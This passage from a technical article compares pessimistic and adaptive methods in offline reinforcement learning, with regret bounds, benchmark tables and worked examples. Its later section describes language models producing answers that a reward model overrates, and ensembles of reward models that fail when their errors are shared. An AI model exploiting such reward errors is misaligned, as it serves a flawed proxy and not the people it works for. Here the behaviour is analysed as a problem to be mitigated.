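An agent that picks the highest average in the records chooses C and earns 0 instead of 1. A single record of C beats A's average about 16% of the time. With 20 actions like C, the chance that at least one looked better than A would be 97%. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is likely to be much too high. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation between the policy and the errors. It is worse in problems with many steps, where records rarely cover every action in every situation.

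A pessimistic agent subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each action's recorded average before comparing the actions. Here the margin is two standard errors, or 2/√n for an action with n records, and the agent chooses A. The same rule usually rejects C even when C is excellent. If C's true average were 2, its single record would have to exceed 2.92 for the agent to choose it, which would happen only 18% of the time.

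A Bayesian agent can also avoid the mistake, because it combines the raw averages with a prior. Suppose its prior for each action's true average is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It then estimates C at 0.66 and A at about 1.01, so it takes A if it has only one choice. If it will choose 1,000 times and see the results, it has a reason to try C, which has about a 21% chance of being better than A.

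### What theory says in favour of pessimism

Jin and colleagues proved a guarantee for a pessimistic agent. Suppose that every estimate is within its margin of the truth. If the agent picks action c when the best action is a, then

true value of c ≥ estimate(c) − margin(c) ≥ estimate(a) − margin(a) ≥ true value of a − 2 · margin(a).

The regret is therefore at most twice the margin of the best action. In the example this is 0.2, however little the records contain about C. With margins of two standard errors, all three estimates are within their margins about 87% of the time. For problems with several steps, the bound is twice the expected sum of the margins along the best policy's path. The theorem does not require the records to cover every action, but they must come from the environment the agent will face. If the records barely cover the best action, the bound is too large to be useful.

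Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, showed that worst-case regret alone does not favour pessimism. They studied rules that choose the action with the highest value of

(average in the records) + α/√n.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it neutral, and a positive α makes it optimistic. For any α within a certain range around zero, the worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest any rule can achieve. In the worst case, a pessimistic rule does badly because the action with the fewest records is the best one, and an optimistic rule does badly because that action is poor.

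Comparing the rules problem by problem does not show which is best either. Xiao and colleagues proved that for any rule there are problems where its regret is arbitrarily many times that of another rule with a near-optimal worst case. They then proposed a criterion that does favour pessimism. It divides a rule's regret by the error in estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. The pessimistic rule's ratio grows very slowly with the amount of data, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do worse by an unlimited factor.

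This criterion is strictest when the records contain good information about the best action. That is reasonable if a competent doctor chose the treatments, because the best ones will then appear often, but it is less convincing if the choices were poor. In simulations with 100 actions, pessimism did best when the records came mostly from the best or tenth-best action, and optimism did best when the good actions were rarely recorded. Xiao and colleagues also considered records that cover a random subset of actions well. Optimism then has the better regret bound only if the subset contains all the worst actions and none of the good ones, which becomes very unlikely as the number of actions grows.

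### Adapting during use

Researchers experimenting with Bayesian agents try to exploit the agents' chance to learn after deployment. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) describes a driver whose records cover main roads well and side streets poorly. A pessimistic driver always takes the main road, while an adaptive one tries a side street and turns back if it is blocked.

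Their agent keeps several estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. It trains its policy to act well under any weighting of these estimates. During use, it shifts weight towards the estimates that best match what it observes.

In one test, the agent must leave a room with four doors, three of them locked, and a small photograph shows which one is open. If an agent with a fixed policy misreads the photograph, it keeps trying the same locked door. The adaptive agent tries another door, and it often succeeded even when only one of its estimates was right. A pessimistic agent did poorly in such cases because wrong estimates made it avoid the correct door. The task suits adaptation because an agent that tries a wrong door loses only time.

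The gains were smaller in mazes the agents had not seen. After training on records from 200 mazes, the adaptive agent solved 31% of new ones and the pessimistic agent 23%. With 1,000 training mazes, they solved 79% and 75% respectively, each with a spread of about 4 points between training runs.

Ghosh and colleagues also used D4RL, a standard collection of datasets, mostly of simulated robots learning to move. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. On five datasets recorded from partly trained robots, the adaptive agent averaged 81.1 and SAC-N, a pessimistic method, averaged 80.0. The two did equally well on random or expert data. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement relatively minor and suggest that these datasets seldom leave several distinct possibilities open.

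The comparison measures what adaptation adds to a pessimistic agent, because the adaptive agent was built on SAC-N, which uses the lowest of several estimates. It therefore provides little evidence about whether adaptation can replace pessimism.

### Removing the penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested an agent with no penalty for uncertainty. In their first example, an agent chooses between two slot machines but has records from only one, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the machine it knows. Without a penalty, it briefly tries the other machine, then keeps playing the better one. Over 100 rounds, trying the other machine loses a little reward if that machine is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

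For harder tasks, NEUBAY learns 100 models of the environment from the recorded data. It then trains a policy with memory to do well on average across simulated runs, each using one of the models. During use, the policy can draw on its memory to infer which models fit the real environment.

Without a penalty, the agent tends to overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. NEUBAY reduces this error by simulating further ahead. After H simulated steps, the agent values an action at

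(discounted simulated rewards for H steps) + γᴴ · (estimated value of the situation reached),

where γ is the discount per step. The overestimation comes mainly from the last term. If γ is 0.99, that term has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. Small errors in a model also add up over a long simulation, so NEUBAY stops a run when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the records. It typically simulates 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues made it stop much earlier, its average on the D4RL movement tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

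The agent therefore still uses its uncertainty to decide how far to trust a simulation, but not to lower the reward. To test the penalty, Ni and colleagues scaled the models' disagreement so that it averaged 1 in the records, then subtracted λ times the scaled disagreement from each simulated reward.

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL movement, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
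| NeoRL movement, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant in a maze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A small penalty made almost no difference on the D4RL movement tasks, and a large one hurt performance on every group. The comparison somewhat favours the agent without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings at λ = 0 and kept most of them fixed when they changed λ.

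The averages also hide large differences between datasets. A penalty of 0.2 raised the score on one dataset from a moderately skilled hopping robot from 54.2 to 105.8, while a penalty of 5 reduced the score on random data from a walking robot from 34.1 to 0. Choosing the best of the five penalties for each D4RL movement dataset would give an average of 86.8, but nobody could know the right penalty from the records alone. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also exaggerates the result, for the same reason that action C looked good.

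NEUBAY was competitive with other methods but not the best overall. On the D4RL movement tasks, it scored 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method, VIPO. On NeoRL, whose records cover a narrower range of behaviour, NEUBAY scored 64.7 and VIPO 73.3. Over all six ant mazes, NEUBAY scored about 29, compared with 64.9 for LEQ, another pessimistic method.

Ni and colleagues grouped the 33 datasets by the quality and variety of the recorded behaviour. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate variety, and only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and little variety. This broadly fits the theory, since a pessimistic agent loses little by staying close to data that contains good behaviour. The ant maze results fit less well. NEUBAY trailed by a wide margin there, but adding a penalty made it perform even worse, so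 its weakness probably lies in modelling and exploring the mazes.

The benchmarks hardly test the Bayesian agent's main advantage. When Ni and colleagues removed the agent's memory, its average score fell only to 75.8 on the D4RL movement tasks and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. The score fell from 43.2 to 1.3 in the mazes, where the agent must work out the layout as it goes.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes scoring agents over several consecutive episodes, in environments that may differ from the recorded one. The paper argues that pessimism has a hidden drawback if an agent will go on learning, because the agent may never try an action that its training has made extremely unlikely. It accepts that some pessimism may still be necessary, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The proposal is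 sensible, but the paper includes no new experiments, so the size of the drawback remains uncertain.

A method can use long simulations alongside an uncertainty penalty rather than in place of one. ADM-v2, a 2026 method discussed in Ni and Derman's paper, simulates whole episodes and also penalises uncertainty. In its tests, long simulations were most useful when the penalty was strong.

### Language models and several reward models

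Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a *reward model*, which has learned to predict people's preferences from a fixed set of comparisons. The language model can learn to produce unusual answers that the reward model overrates.

The simplest case is *best-of-N*, in which the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than every good answer. The reward model then picks a bad answer 1% of the time with N = 10 and 63% of the time with N = 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to this problem by subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each score before choosing.

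One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The following example uses three reward models and multiplies the variance by 0.1.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.1 · variance |
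|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7, 7, 6 | 6.7 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Overrated by two models | 10, 9, 3 | 7.3 | 3 | 6.4 |
| Overrated by all three | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If only the first two answers are available, the average rule picks the overrated one and the other two rules pick the ordinary one. The variance rule would also pick the overrated one if the multiple were below about 0.07. All three rules pick the third answer if it is available.

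If the uncertainty about a score is normally distributed, the variance rule gives an answer the same value as Hansen and Sargent's robust agent would. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* uses this kind of worst-case reasoning to turn a distribution of scores into a single reward.

The simplest safeguard is to score each answer with several reward models and use the lowest score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that this works as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the idea to a method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the lowest of the rewards implied by several trained language models.

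These safeguards depend on the reward models making different mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of overrating a certain kind of bad answer. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it only about once in 3,000 cases, but if they share the same errors, all five do so in 20% of cases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different models or random starting points does not guarantee different errors. It cites a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who found that disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors. They attributed this partly to having built all the models from the same language model.

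Earlier experiments had similar results. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that the lowest-score and variance rules reduced the harm from over-optimisation compared with a single reward model, though they used a larger reward model in place of human judges. That year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped more when their members were pretrained separately, but even then the language model could exploit errors that all the members shared.

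Adding more models cannot correct an error they all share, so a designer may need other signs of uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists several, including a language model's stated confidence in its own judgement.

### Rare, severe failures

Average scores on these benchmarks are a poor measure of the risk of disaster. Suppose one agent always scores 90, while another scores 95 in 98% of episodes and 0 in the other 2%. The second has the higher average, 93.1. If each failure scored -1,000 instead of 0, its average would be 73.1.

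The tests are also too short to reveal uncommon failures reliably. Ni and colleagues trained NEUBAY six times on each dataset and usually ran each trained agent for 20 episodes. An agent that fails in 1% of episodes has an 82% chance of completing 20 episodes without failing.

Differences between training runs matter too, because a user may deploy only one trained agent. On one dataset from a walking robot, NEUBAY had the highest average, 106.4, but its standard deviation between runs was 23. The best earlier method, CBOP, averaged 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A user who needs to avoid a poorly performing agent might prefer CBOP.

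Researchers usually tune these agents by testing them in the real environment, as Ni and colleagues did for NEUBAY. This is harmless when that environment is a simulator, but in a hospital it would expose patients to the experiments that offline learning is meant to avoid.

Pessimism about unfamiliar actions does not protect an agent from rare dangers in familiar ones. Suppose action A in the first example also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points. Its true average is then about 0 instead of 1, but there is a 67% chance that its 400 records contain no such loss. In that case, the agent still estimates A at about 1, with a margin of 0.1.

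A margin that allowed for a loss of this size would be far larger. For rewards that can vary by 1,000 points, a standard 95% bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a margin of about 68 points for A, 136 for B and 1,358 for C. The agent would again choose A, but only because A has the most records.
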